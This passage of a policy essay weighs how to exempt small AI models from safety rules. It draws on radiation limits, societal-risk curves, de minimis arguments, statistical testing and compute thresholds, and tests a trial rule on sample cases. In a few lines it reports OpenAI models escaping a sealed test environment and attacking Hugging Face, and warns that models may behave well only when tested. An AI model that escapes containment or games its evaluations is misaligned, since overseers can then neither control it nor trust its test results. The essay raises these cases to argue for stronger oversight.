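Radiation regulators also limit the size of the harm. The IAEA and the International Commission on Radiological Protection would not exempt an activity with an "appreciable likelihood" of an accident that broke the usual criteria, but neither gives a number for "appreciable".

Take an unlikely event that just reaches the IAEA's cap of one millisievert. If it has a chance of one in 100 a year, the expected dose is:

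1 millisievert × 1/100 = 10 microsieverts

That equals the ordinary trivial dose. For rarer events, the cap is much stricter than a limit on expected dose would be. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 sieverts has an expected dose of only 10 microsieverts, but 10 sieverts at once would kill a person within weeks. The cap still allows only one millisievert, which carries about a one in 20,000 risk of fatal cancer.

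But the cap applies to each person, so it doesn't limit the size of a disaster. If an unlikely event gave a million people one millisievert each, the linear model would predict 50 deaths.

For self-luminous products, which glow because they contain a little tritium or similar material, the US NRC's *§ 32.23 Same* (1969) requires failures to be less likely the higher the dose they would cause. The doses are in a companion table, the NRC's *§ 32.24 Same* (1969). As a guide, failures that give someone a whole-body dose above 5 millisieverts should happen no more than once a year for every 10,000 units sold, and those that give more than 150 millisieverts no more than once a year for every million.

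Between those steps the dose rises thirtyfold and the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold, so the rule is stricter on severe failures than simple proportion would require. But the scale stops at 150 millisieverts. The frequency limits also apply per unit, so a company that sold 10 million units could have ten of the worst failures every year. This is tolerable mainly because each unit contains so little radioactive material.

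### Curves for large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants and other major hazards have to deal with accidents that kill many people at once. Some of them use a *societal-risk curve*, which sets the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. For decades, Dutch authorities used this one for sites that handle dangerous substances, starting at ten deaths:

highest frequency per year = 1/1,000 ÷ N²

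Because the formula squares the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths (at least) | Highest frequency per year | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

If the expected toll were constant, the last column would stay the same. The Dutch curve instead treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each. This has some justification, since a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, but it also means spending more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one.

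The industrial sites in the earlier example, which HSE's limits allowed, would exceed the Dutch curve. Each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of killing 1,000 people, which is 1,000 times the frequency the curve gives for that many deaths. At 50 deaths, the curve gives one in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's one in 5,000. But HSE treats risks above its figure as intolerable, whereas Dutch authorities could exceed theirs if they gave reasons.

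The Dutch government also had a lower curve, at a hundredth of these frequencies, and called risks below it negligible. It dropped that curve in the 1990s and kept the upper one.

A plant can fail the curve test even though its expected death toll is lower than that of a plant that passes. Suppose a plant has only one possible accident, which would kill exactly ten people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 a year. It fails, with an expected toll of 0.00011 deaths a year. A plant that sits exactly on the curve at every accident size from ten deaths up passes, with an expected toll of about 0.0002 deaths a year. A regulator would want to look at the expected toll as well.

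The more serious problem for AI arises at very high death tolls. For 100 million deaths, the formula gives a frequency of once every 10^19 years, a period about 700 million times the age of the universe. Nobody could show that any activity met such a limit, so in practice the curve would forbid anything that could conceivably cause a disaster of that size.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever right to ignore a risk merely because it is improbable. Martin Peterson defended a version of this practice in a 2002 article, and Lundgren and Stefánsson rejected his version in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020).

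Peterson thought any exact cut-off was arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of one in a million is negligible and a risk of 1.00001 in a million is not. He rejected comparisons with natural risks because some of them, such as radon, are serious. He also rejected the view that a risk is negligible if nobody could later detect the harm, using an example from Sven Ove Hansson. Suppose that three substances each cause a disease that kills five of every 1,000 people exposed. If almost nobody else dies of the disease, investigators can identify the victims. If ten of the 1,000 would have died of it anyway, investigators can tell that there were five extra deaths but not which ones they were. If 100 would have died anyway, they can't distinguish the five extra deaths from random variation. The three substances are equally deadly, so whether the harm can be detected doesn't determine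 whether the risk is negligible.

Peterson concluded that the limit exists but is vague, much as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. He thought nobody doubted that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion was negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson replied that whether it is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In a population of 10^20, it would kill 100 million people. Among the 8 billion people alive today, it comes to 0.008 expected deaths, so Peterson's example is safe for now, but it would be unsafe to adopt a rule that ignores population size.

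Once the size of the population matters, someone has to choose which population to count. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death. Ten deaths are expected, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. If these people live in 1,000 towns of 10,000 and each town assesses the chemical separately, the expected number of deaths per town is 0.01, which each town may reasonably call negligible. Together, the towns would then have ignored a risk that is almost certain to kill at least one person. The alternative is to assess the risk to the whole population over time, including the risk from every other chemical that people will be exposed to, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no real decision-maker could do this.

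The first half of this dilemma seems right, and it describes the mistake the EPA made with Kentucky's exemptions. The second half requires more precision than a regulator needs. The NRC's 1990 estimates of collective dose from smoke detectors and lantern mantles were rough but good enough to show which products mattered.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two playground paints differ only in that one can, very rarely, cause cancer in children with an unusual condition. A rule that ignores the risk ranks the paints as equal, though the safer one is plainly better. Britain's HSE avoids this objection because employers must still reduce risks that are already below its negligible level where they reasonably can. A law that exempts small AI models from every safety duty leaves only ordinary liability as a fallback.

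Terje Aven and a co-author answered that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", according to a reply by Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The philosopher Martin Smith would ignore risks that are abnormal instead of improbable. An abnormal event is roughly one that would call for a special explanation. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but needs no special explanation, so Smith's rule would not ignore it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) argued against this version too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*. Smith's rule would also be a poor guide to AI, because people know little yet about what is normal for new models.

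Another weakness of cut-offs is that the result can depend on how finely an analyst divides outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) pointed out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that almost any outcome can be divided into versions so specific that each falls below the threshold. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and an analyst divides this into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each with its own target and method. Each scenario then has a one-in-100-million chance, so with a cut-off of one in a million, the analyst would ignore all 1,000 and report no risk.

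The repair they describe is to rank outcomes from best to worst and find the probability of a result at least as bad as each one. The Dutch curve does this by counting accidents with *N* or more deaths, so dividing an accident into more detailed scenarios doesn't help a plant pass. In the philosophers' version, outcomes in the extreme tail count only as tie-breakers, which also deals with the playground paints case. But if the threshold were one in a million, a one-in-two-million chance of killing 100 million people would count only as a tie-breaker, despite an expected toll of 50 deaths.

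### The cost of never ignoring them

Refusing to ignore any probability also leads to trouble. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks good. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket for 10^50,000 years has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

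Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three implications. On a *reckless* theory, any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. On a *timid* theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Timidity has strange results, though it may sound sensible. If value has an upper limit, for instance, the importance of helping people here could depend on how many happy lives there are in distant galaxies.

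The same problem arises with harms. A reckless regulator would accept any cost to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently large disaster, so anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could stop any project. Ordinary policy rarely gets that far because the number of people alive is finite. Take a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of killing everyone. At the American transport officials' figure of about $13 million per death prevented:

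8 billion deaths × 1/1,000,000,000,000 × $13 million = $104,000 per year

A regulator who counts only people now alive can therefore multiply probabilities by deaths without banning everything. The paradox starts to affect policy when someone also counts all the people who might live in the future, because the resulting figure is much larger.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that people can put aside when it gives bad results. That is reasonable advice for someone in a thought experiment about bargaining with the devil, but a regulator who followed it would have to justify that choice in court and find another way to decide.

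*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worry is irrelevant to advanced AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for it are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer for frontier models, but it doesn't settle the question for exemptions, which are justified on the grounds that the exempt models have a tiny chance of causing a disaster.

### Three million trials without a failure

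To exempt a model because its chance of disaster is below one in a million, somebody has to show that it is. Testing alone can seldom do this. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

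Under the statistical *rule of three*, a thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three in 1,000. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once. At $250 for each attempt at a long hacking task, three million attempts would cost $750 million, about ten times Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP.

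That would still bound only the risk per trial. If people used the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Rewording one question a million times gives far less information than asking a million different questions, and a model that recognises tests may behave well in every test but still fail in real use.

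### Certifying a neural network

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that AI regulators borrow a standard from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Under this plan, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. The developer then uses statistical software to calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model.

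Their example is a car's emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The testing software starts with a photo that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, scratches on the lens or random noise. For each copy, it records the network's confidence score for the most likely wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The software repeats this for many photos, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

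The bell curve is meant to avoid the enormous samples that the rule of three demands, but the margin brings them back. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use this to work out the necessary sample in advance, but they don't give the answer for their own target. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, it is:

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10^−9)²) = 2.3 × 10^18 photos

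At a million photos a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. For a target of one in 100, the same formula gives about 23,000 photos, which is practical.

The evidence for the method's accuracy also doesn't show that it is precise enough for rare catastrophes. On small aviation networks, its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. In a test on language, it estimated a success rate of 94.44 percent when the true rate was 94.61 percent. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the acceptable failure rate is a few percent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

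Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. The certificate covers only the conditions that the authority chose, and it leaves out malicious use, which is how many of the worst AI scenarios begin. Language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve, in which case the guarantee does not hold. Random sampling can also miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw and let an unsafe system pass.

The proposal's most useful requirement is that an authority publish the failure rate it accepts. None of the AI laws now requires this. The method suits narrow systems with fairly common failures, such as software that misreads one scan in 500, but it can't support an exemption that depends on a catastrophe being extremely unlikely.

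### When the argument is wrong

Engineers estimate very small probabilities by calculation instead of by testing whole systems. Suppose a tank has three safety valves, each of which sticks once in 1,000 uses. If the valves fail independently, all three will stick together once in a billion uses. Engineers can check the figure for each valve with a few thousand trials. But if there is a one-in-100,000 chance that the whole batch is faulty and all three valves stick, the true risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated risk.

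Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that every very low estimate has this problem. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Take a claimed risk of one in a billion, a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is:

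1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999 + 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

Including the possibility of a mistake raises the estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the claimed risk. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the estimate. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster after a flaw were both one in 1,000, which raises the total to just over one in a million.

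The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. By one estimate, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen in serious work with known dangers. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

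Particle colliders provide the best-known case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each gives a 0.3 percent chance of at least one flaw. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety case. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion, but it depended on further assumptions.

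*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster below 10^−40 for the larger collider at CERN. No argument about new physics is reliable enough to support a number that small. The written safety case was better because it relied on three arguments instead of one: that any tiny black holes would evaporate; that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous; and that old dense stars would not have survived if dangerous black holes were possible.

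Relying on more than one argument greatly reduces the risk from mistakes if the arguments' flaws are independent. If two such arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the calculation above, the contribution from mistakes would then fall from one in 10 million to one in 10 billion. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team try to show that the activity is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally.

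The weak point in Ord and colleagues' method is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit is the hardest figure to estimate. A flawed proof of safety does not make an activity dangerous, and a critic can produce almost any answer by choosing this number. Some people also worry that the method would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. By the same reasoning, a regulator should check whether any route to disaster exists.

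### Bounding the worst case

An exemption could therefore be based on a limit to the possible harm instead of an estimate of its probability. Radiation rules already do this in part. The IAEA bases its automatic exemption limits on "limiting (bounding)" scenarios, and a smoke detector contains only a tiny amount of americium, which is the most that any fire or accident could release.

Some AI systems have similar limits. Imagine a model that sorts parcels in 2,000 warehouses and can do nothing except choose a conveyor belt. If the most it could do in a day is ruin $200,000 of goods at each site, then the worst day, with every copy failing together, would cost:

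2,000 × $200,000 = $400 million

That is a large sum, but it is below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in California's law. The calculation doesn't use a failure probability, so nobody has to run three million trials to estimate one. It also assumes that all the copies fail at once, so it already accounts for correlated failure.

The bound on harm applies only to the model as currently deployed. If the company lets the same model drive forklifts, the model can kill people, and the exemption should end. A sensible rule would specify the conditions that keep the harm small, such as limits on what the software can control, how many copies run and whether it can reach the internet. It would require the developer to report changes to those conditions, as the IAEA does for radiation. It could also exclude systems that write and run their own code, much as toxicologists exclude the most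 potent carcinogens from their threshold.

The harm from a general-purpose model is much harder to bound. Its developer would have to list every way that people might use it, and someone could add a new use at any time by connecting the model to other software. If the developer has published the weights, it can't enforce any conditions on use. Keeping a model inside a sealed test environment limits the harm while the seal holds, but OpenAI's models got out of theirs and attacked Hugging Face. Passing a capability test is even weaker evidence that the harm is limited, because a test shows only the least a model can do.

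Several of the criticisms above also apply to bounds. Levy and Perl warn that an authority can define the conditions badly and so certify the wrong thing. By Lundgren and Stefánsson's reasoning, a bound on each system does little to limit the total harm. A thousand exempt systems that could each kill 40 people would all be under California's floor of more than 50 deaths, but a flaw they shared could kill 40,000.

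The argument for the bound can also be wrong. With the figures used earlier, a one-in-1,000 chance that the bound is mistaken and a one-in-10,000 chance a year of 100 million deaths if it is would give:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 100,000,000 deaths = 10 deaths per year

One in 10,000 is absurdly high for the parcel sorter, because a conveyor belt could not kill 100 million people even if the company has underestimated the damage. It is much harder to say that the figure is too high for a general-purpose model that can write code and give advice on biology.

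## Testing an exemption rule for AI against cases

A limit on possible harm can justify exempting an AI system that sorts parcels, but hardly any general-purpose model would qualify. A rule that also exempts small general-purpose models needs other conditions. Several published proposals contain suitable ones, and testing them on specific cases is the best way to see whether they work together.

### The free tier in a draft treaty

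The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building such a system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, divide training runs into three tiers:

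- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone can train a model without approval or oversight.

The treaty also lets anyone keep chips outside monitored facilities if the chips together have no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. On that hardware, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10^24 takes two years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster can therefore train up to the limit of the free tier but would struggle to reach the banned tier. The treaty forbids owners from networking exempt clusters into a larger one or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

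Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the 10^22 FLOP threshold: hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have "so far appeared to be innocuous". They call their numbers guesses. The second reason is based on the models people have built so far, which is weak evidence about specialised ones. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so a dangerous biological model of the same size would be exempt.

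The free tier also depends on another part of the treaty, which bans research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI. The ban doesn't cover research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues assume that without the ban, the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold a year, and they warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. A country that adopted the 10^22 threshold without the research ban would have to keep lowering it.

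### Choosing what to measure

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from a rule's purpose. A law meant to help start-ups can exempt companies with low revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse should depend on what models can do. They caution against using ordinary measures of company size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built an influential model when it was still small.

They also ask when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does fairly well on all three, but outsiders may never see the training data. Outside checks matter because developers may otherwise exempt themselves. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring software but in effect lets them decide whether their software is covered. Researchers who looked at 391 employers found audits from only 18.

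A limit on hardware has to match the limit on training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how governments could pause large training runs. As examples of limits in regulatory proposals, they cite 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. Even a cluster with a tenth of that speed, which would be exempt, could reach the training limit in under two weeks:

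10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

The treaty's two limits fit together much better, although inspectors would have a hard time finding every cluster of 17 chips.

### A trial rule

The rule below is an illustration, and its numbers are only starting points. A model is exempt from special controls if it is not on the exclusion list and meets either the compute limit or the outcome bound.

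1. *Compute limit.* Training took no more than 10^23 FLOP. This figure expires on 31 December 2027. If the regulator has not renewed or replaced it by then, developers of models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP have to send a notice.
2. *Outcome bound.* Even if every copy failed at once, the harm would stay below 50 deaths or serious injuries and below $1 billion in damage. The developer has to write down the restrictions on use that guarantee this.
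3. *Exclusion list.* The list covers models trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants, models built to break into computers, and models that carry out research to make general-purpose AI more capable.
4. *Aggregation rule.* All the training that went into a model counts, whoever did it. For the outcome bound, all copies and all agents in a team count together.
5. *Notification tier.* Three kinds of doubtful model owe only a notice: those between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, those trained on biological sequences that are not on the exclusion list, and adaptations of a public model that are no better than the original on published tests of dangerous abilities.

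Any other model needs a full assessment before anyone uses it, including inside the company.

The compute limit starts from the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote that they did not expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous, given the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, 16 months of progress reduces that to:

10^24 ÷ 6^(16/12) ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP

This rounds to 10^23. The calculation adjusts a judgment for its age but does not make the judgment any more reliable.

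A stricter rule would require every exempt model to meet both the compute limit and the outcome bound. But nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so even a student's small chatbot would fail the outcome bound. Requiring only one of the two tests exempts some small general-purpose models on compute alone. Compute is the weakest evidence the rule accepts, and relying on it is the main reason for the expiry date.

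The notice would state the model's compute, training data and purpose, and give a contact. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed advance notice as the first duty for developers of frontier models, which governments could later expand into risk assessments and then prior approval. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act is similar, requiring developers only to report on their models and on incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the whole act as "still a visibility bill at heart". The trial rule would require less information than the act, but from much smaller developers.

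### A spam filter

A conventional spam filter might have 10 million parameters and learn from a billion tokens of email:

6 × 10 million × 1 billion = 6 × 10^16 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the compute limit. The filter is also not on the exclusion list, so the company has no obligations under the rule.

Now suppose the company builds the filter on a large language model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The aggregation rule counts all of that, so the filter has to rely on the outcome bound. It can only deliver a message or move it to a spam folder. If it hid every message for three days before anyone noticed, and each mailbox lost $50 a day, a filter covering 100,000 mailboxes would do this much damage:

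100,000 × 3 × $50 = $15 million

This filter is also exempt, as long as the company does not let the model answer emails or open links. A hospital's filter would need a closer look, because a missing test result can kill someone. If a filter like this one covered 100 million mailboxes, the same failure would cost $15 billion and exceed the bound. Its provider would probably have to file a notice for the adapted model, a trivial expense for a company of that size. The EU classifies spam filters as minimal-risk regardless of how many people depend on one.

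### A university's DNA model

A university uses 10^23 FLOP to train a model on DNA sequences and wants to publish the weights. The model just meets the compute limit, so whether it is exempt depends on the exclusion list.

If the training data include viruses that infect people, the university needs a full assessment before it publishes. If the university left out all the viruses on the list, as Evo 2's developers did, the model falls into the notification tier because it was still trained on biological sequences.

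Leaving the viruses out of the training data may not be enough, because someone who downloads the weights could train the model further on viral genomes. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the original run costs about $70,000, so further training with 1 percent as much compute would cost about $700. A test would be needed to show how much dangerous ability this would add. With the notice, the regulator would at least know that the model exists before the weights are public, when a test can still change the decision.

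The regulator would also have to trust the university's description of the data unless it could inspect them. This is a weakness of lists based on data, though academics often publish their data anyway.

A full assessment could cost more than the model itself. The trial with human novices in the earlier example cost $100,000, excluding laboratory rental. Few university groups could pay that. Unless a public institute did the testing, the rule would in practice ban academic work on these viruses, including vaccine research.

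### A start-up's fine-tuned model

A start-up takes a leading open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer questions about tax. Suppose the original took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what Scher and colleagues give for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 2025, and the start-up adds 1 percent:

5 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^22 = 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP

The start-up's own work amounts to half the limit, but the total is 50 times it. Under the aggregation rule, the model is therefore not automatically exempt. The start-up cannot rely on the outcome bound either, because customers can ask the model about anything.

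The start-up can still use the notification tier if its version does no better than the original on the published tests, because anyone who wanted to misuse its model could download the original instead. The original's developer was far above the limit and should have had a full assessment before it published the weights. The tests have to measure what both models can do without refusals. Otherwise the start-up's version could look more dangerous than the original only because it refuses less.

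The cost of testing is a problem in this case. Attempting each of 78 hacking tasks once costs up to $19,500 in total, more than half of the $35,000 spent on fine-tuning. A regulator that wanted start-ups to use this tier would have to offer cheaper tests or pay for the existing ones.

The regulator could also receive thousands of notices about one popular model. The websites that host adapted models could instead send one notice for each original model, with the number of versions built on it. The regulator would then know how far a flaw in the original might have spread.

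### An unreleased model that does AI research

A company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and does not release it. Hundreds of copies design and run experiments to improve the company's next model. The model's training compute falls between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, both described in *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The model could still be close to the frontier. In a discussion started by backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

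The model is 500 times over the trial rule's compute limit. The exclusion list also covers models that do this kind of research, so the company needs a full assessment even if it argues that the harm is bounded because no customer can reach the model. The list would also cover a distilled version that took only 5 × 10^22 FLOP and met the compute limit.

There are good reasons for excluding this use. A model that writes and runs code could escape, as OpenAI's did. It could also find better training methods, which Scher and colleagues point out could make up for hardware restrictions. A successful research model would therefore weaken the compute limit for everyone else. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (lead author Scott Singer) lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address.

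Training compute doesn't measure how much research a model does, since it is the same whether a company runs ten copies or 10,000. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use all their chips, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, research on capabilities takes 64 percent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. The research figure includes the work of internal AI agents, so it would rise if the company ran more of them.

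Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. But a company with 100,000 chips could still hide 6,000 of them, and if each performed 10^15 operations a second, those chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 19 days.

They also admit that research on capabilities is hard to define precisely. Taken literally, the exclusion list would cover a student's tiny program that searches for better training settings. The list could instead apply only to research that uses more than a certain amount of compute in a year, counting both the model's own work and its experiments.

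### How other rules would treat the same cases

The table assumes that the spam filter is the conventional one and that the university left out the listed viruses.

| Case | California's law | Draft treaty | Trial rule | What decides it in the trial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No duties | Free | Free | Compute limit |
| University's DNA model | No duties | Needs approval | Notice | Exclusion list |
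| Start-up's fine-tuned model | No duties | Needs approval | Notice | Aggregation rule |
| Internal research model | No duties | Banned | Full assessment | Exclusion list |

California's law on frontier models doesn't restrict any of the four, including the research model. The treaty would stop the research model, but it would also send American and Chinese inspectors to a university. The treaty's governing body could presume approval for safe work such as medical technology, so the DNA model might be approved more easily.

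### What compliance costs

There is little evidence on what any of this would cost small developers. Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, and he sees it as an advantage of compute limits that they spare developers below them. That estimate is plausible for a $70 million run, but it doesn't carry over to a $7,000 one. For now, Anthropic's proposed criteria would cover few companies, despite David Sacks's worries about smaller developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

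In the treaty's middle tier, the cost of compliance can be out of proportion to the cost of the run. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where the tier starts, takes 16 chips about a week and costs around $8,400 at $3 an hour per chip. A developer slightly above that threshold would have to submit all its code and data and wait for inspectors from two countries, whose flights could cost more than the run.

A notice is much cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure costs companies relatively little because they already produce much of the information for their own use. If a notice takes eight hours at $100 an hour, it costs $800, or about 1 percent of a run of 10^23 FLOP. Suppose 5,000 developers send one each year:

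5,000 × $800 = $4 million a year

If preventing a death is worth $13 million, preventing an accident that kills 50 people is worth $650 million. The notices would justify their cost if they prevented one such accident about every 160 years. Running ten attempts at each hacking task would cost each developer up to $195,000, or $975 million in total, and would have to prevent three such accidents every two years to justify that cost. This is a strong argument for asking most doubtful developers only for a notice.

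The calculation leaves out the regulator's costs, which could be much larger. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. A notice also can prevent harm only if someone reads and acts on it.

Nobody can give a comparable figure for the dangerous work that a loose limit misses. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's reporting rules, and it did not kill anyone. The trial rule would also miss some dangerous work, because a developer with a much better algorithm could train a dangerous general-purpose model with less than 10^23 FLOP before the limit expired, and a criminal who fine-tuned an open model would not send a notice.

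### Who can change the limit, and how fast

Real and proposed procedures for changing a compute limit differ greatly in speed.

| Rule | Who can change the limit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise it | Review at least every two years; changes start at least 180 days after publication |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament and member states have three months to object, which they can extend by three more |
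| California's law | The legislature | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year |
| Draft treaty | The head of the treaty's technical body | At once if delay poses a security risk, but only for 30 days unless the United States and China both agree |

The dates for the FRONTIER Act come from the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Even if Congress let the official lower the limit, the process could be too slow. Suppose developers start to make rapid progress just after a review. The next review could be two years away, and a new limit would take another half year to start. At a sixfold improvement each year, developers could by then do 88 times as much with the same compute:

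6^2.5 = 88

The trial rule's limit will have lost a factor of about six by the time it expires, after about a year, which is still a lot. The bigger difference is that if officials do nothing, the old limit stays in force under the FRONTIER Act, while developers start sending notices under the trial rule. EPA announced in April 2021 that PFAS were unlikely to qualify for its low-volume exemption, but the rule excluding them took effect only in January 2025. An expiry date would have forced the agency to defend the exemption or let it lapse.

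Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit using broad capability tests. If a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute, the panel can lower the limit. For example, if a new model needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP to match one that took 10^25, the panel would cut the limit by the same factor of five, from 10^23 to 2 × 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They would not use tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger, since these miss dangers nobody has thought of. Broad tests can also mislead, because a developer can train a model to do well on them.

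The trial rule could borrow the treaty's emergency power and let a regulator lower the limit immediately for 30 days. Increases could wait for the 180 days in the FRONTIER Act, because setting the limit too high could allow the release of a dangerous model, while keeping it too low for six months only creates some paperwork for developers. Developers in the middle of a run would need some protection if the limit suddenly dropped. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 73 days on 16 H100s, and a university that started one lawfully should be able to finish it and send a notice.

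### What reopens an exemption

Some changes should end an exemption whatever the limit is. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" lists useful examples, including publishing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, or adding a new feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Under the trial rule, the spam filter would lose its exemption when it started to answer emails. A serious incident, including an escape that hurt nobody, should also end an exemption.

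If a test showed that an exempt model could help a novice make a weapon, the regulator would have to recheck every model with similar training data or compute. It could find those in the notification tier from their notices, but it would have no list of the models that are exempt without notice. The EU has a panel of scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls outside the EU's numerical limits. A similar panel could reopen exemptions under the trial rule, and outside researchers could send it their evidence.

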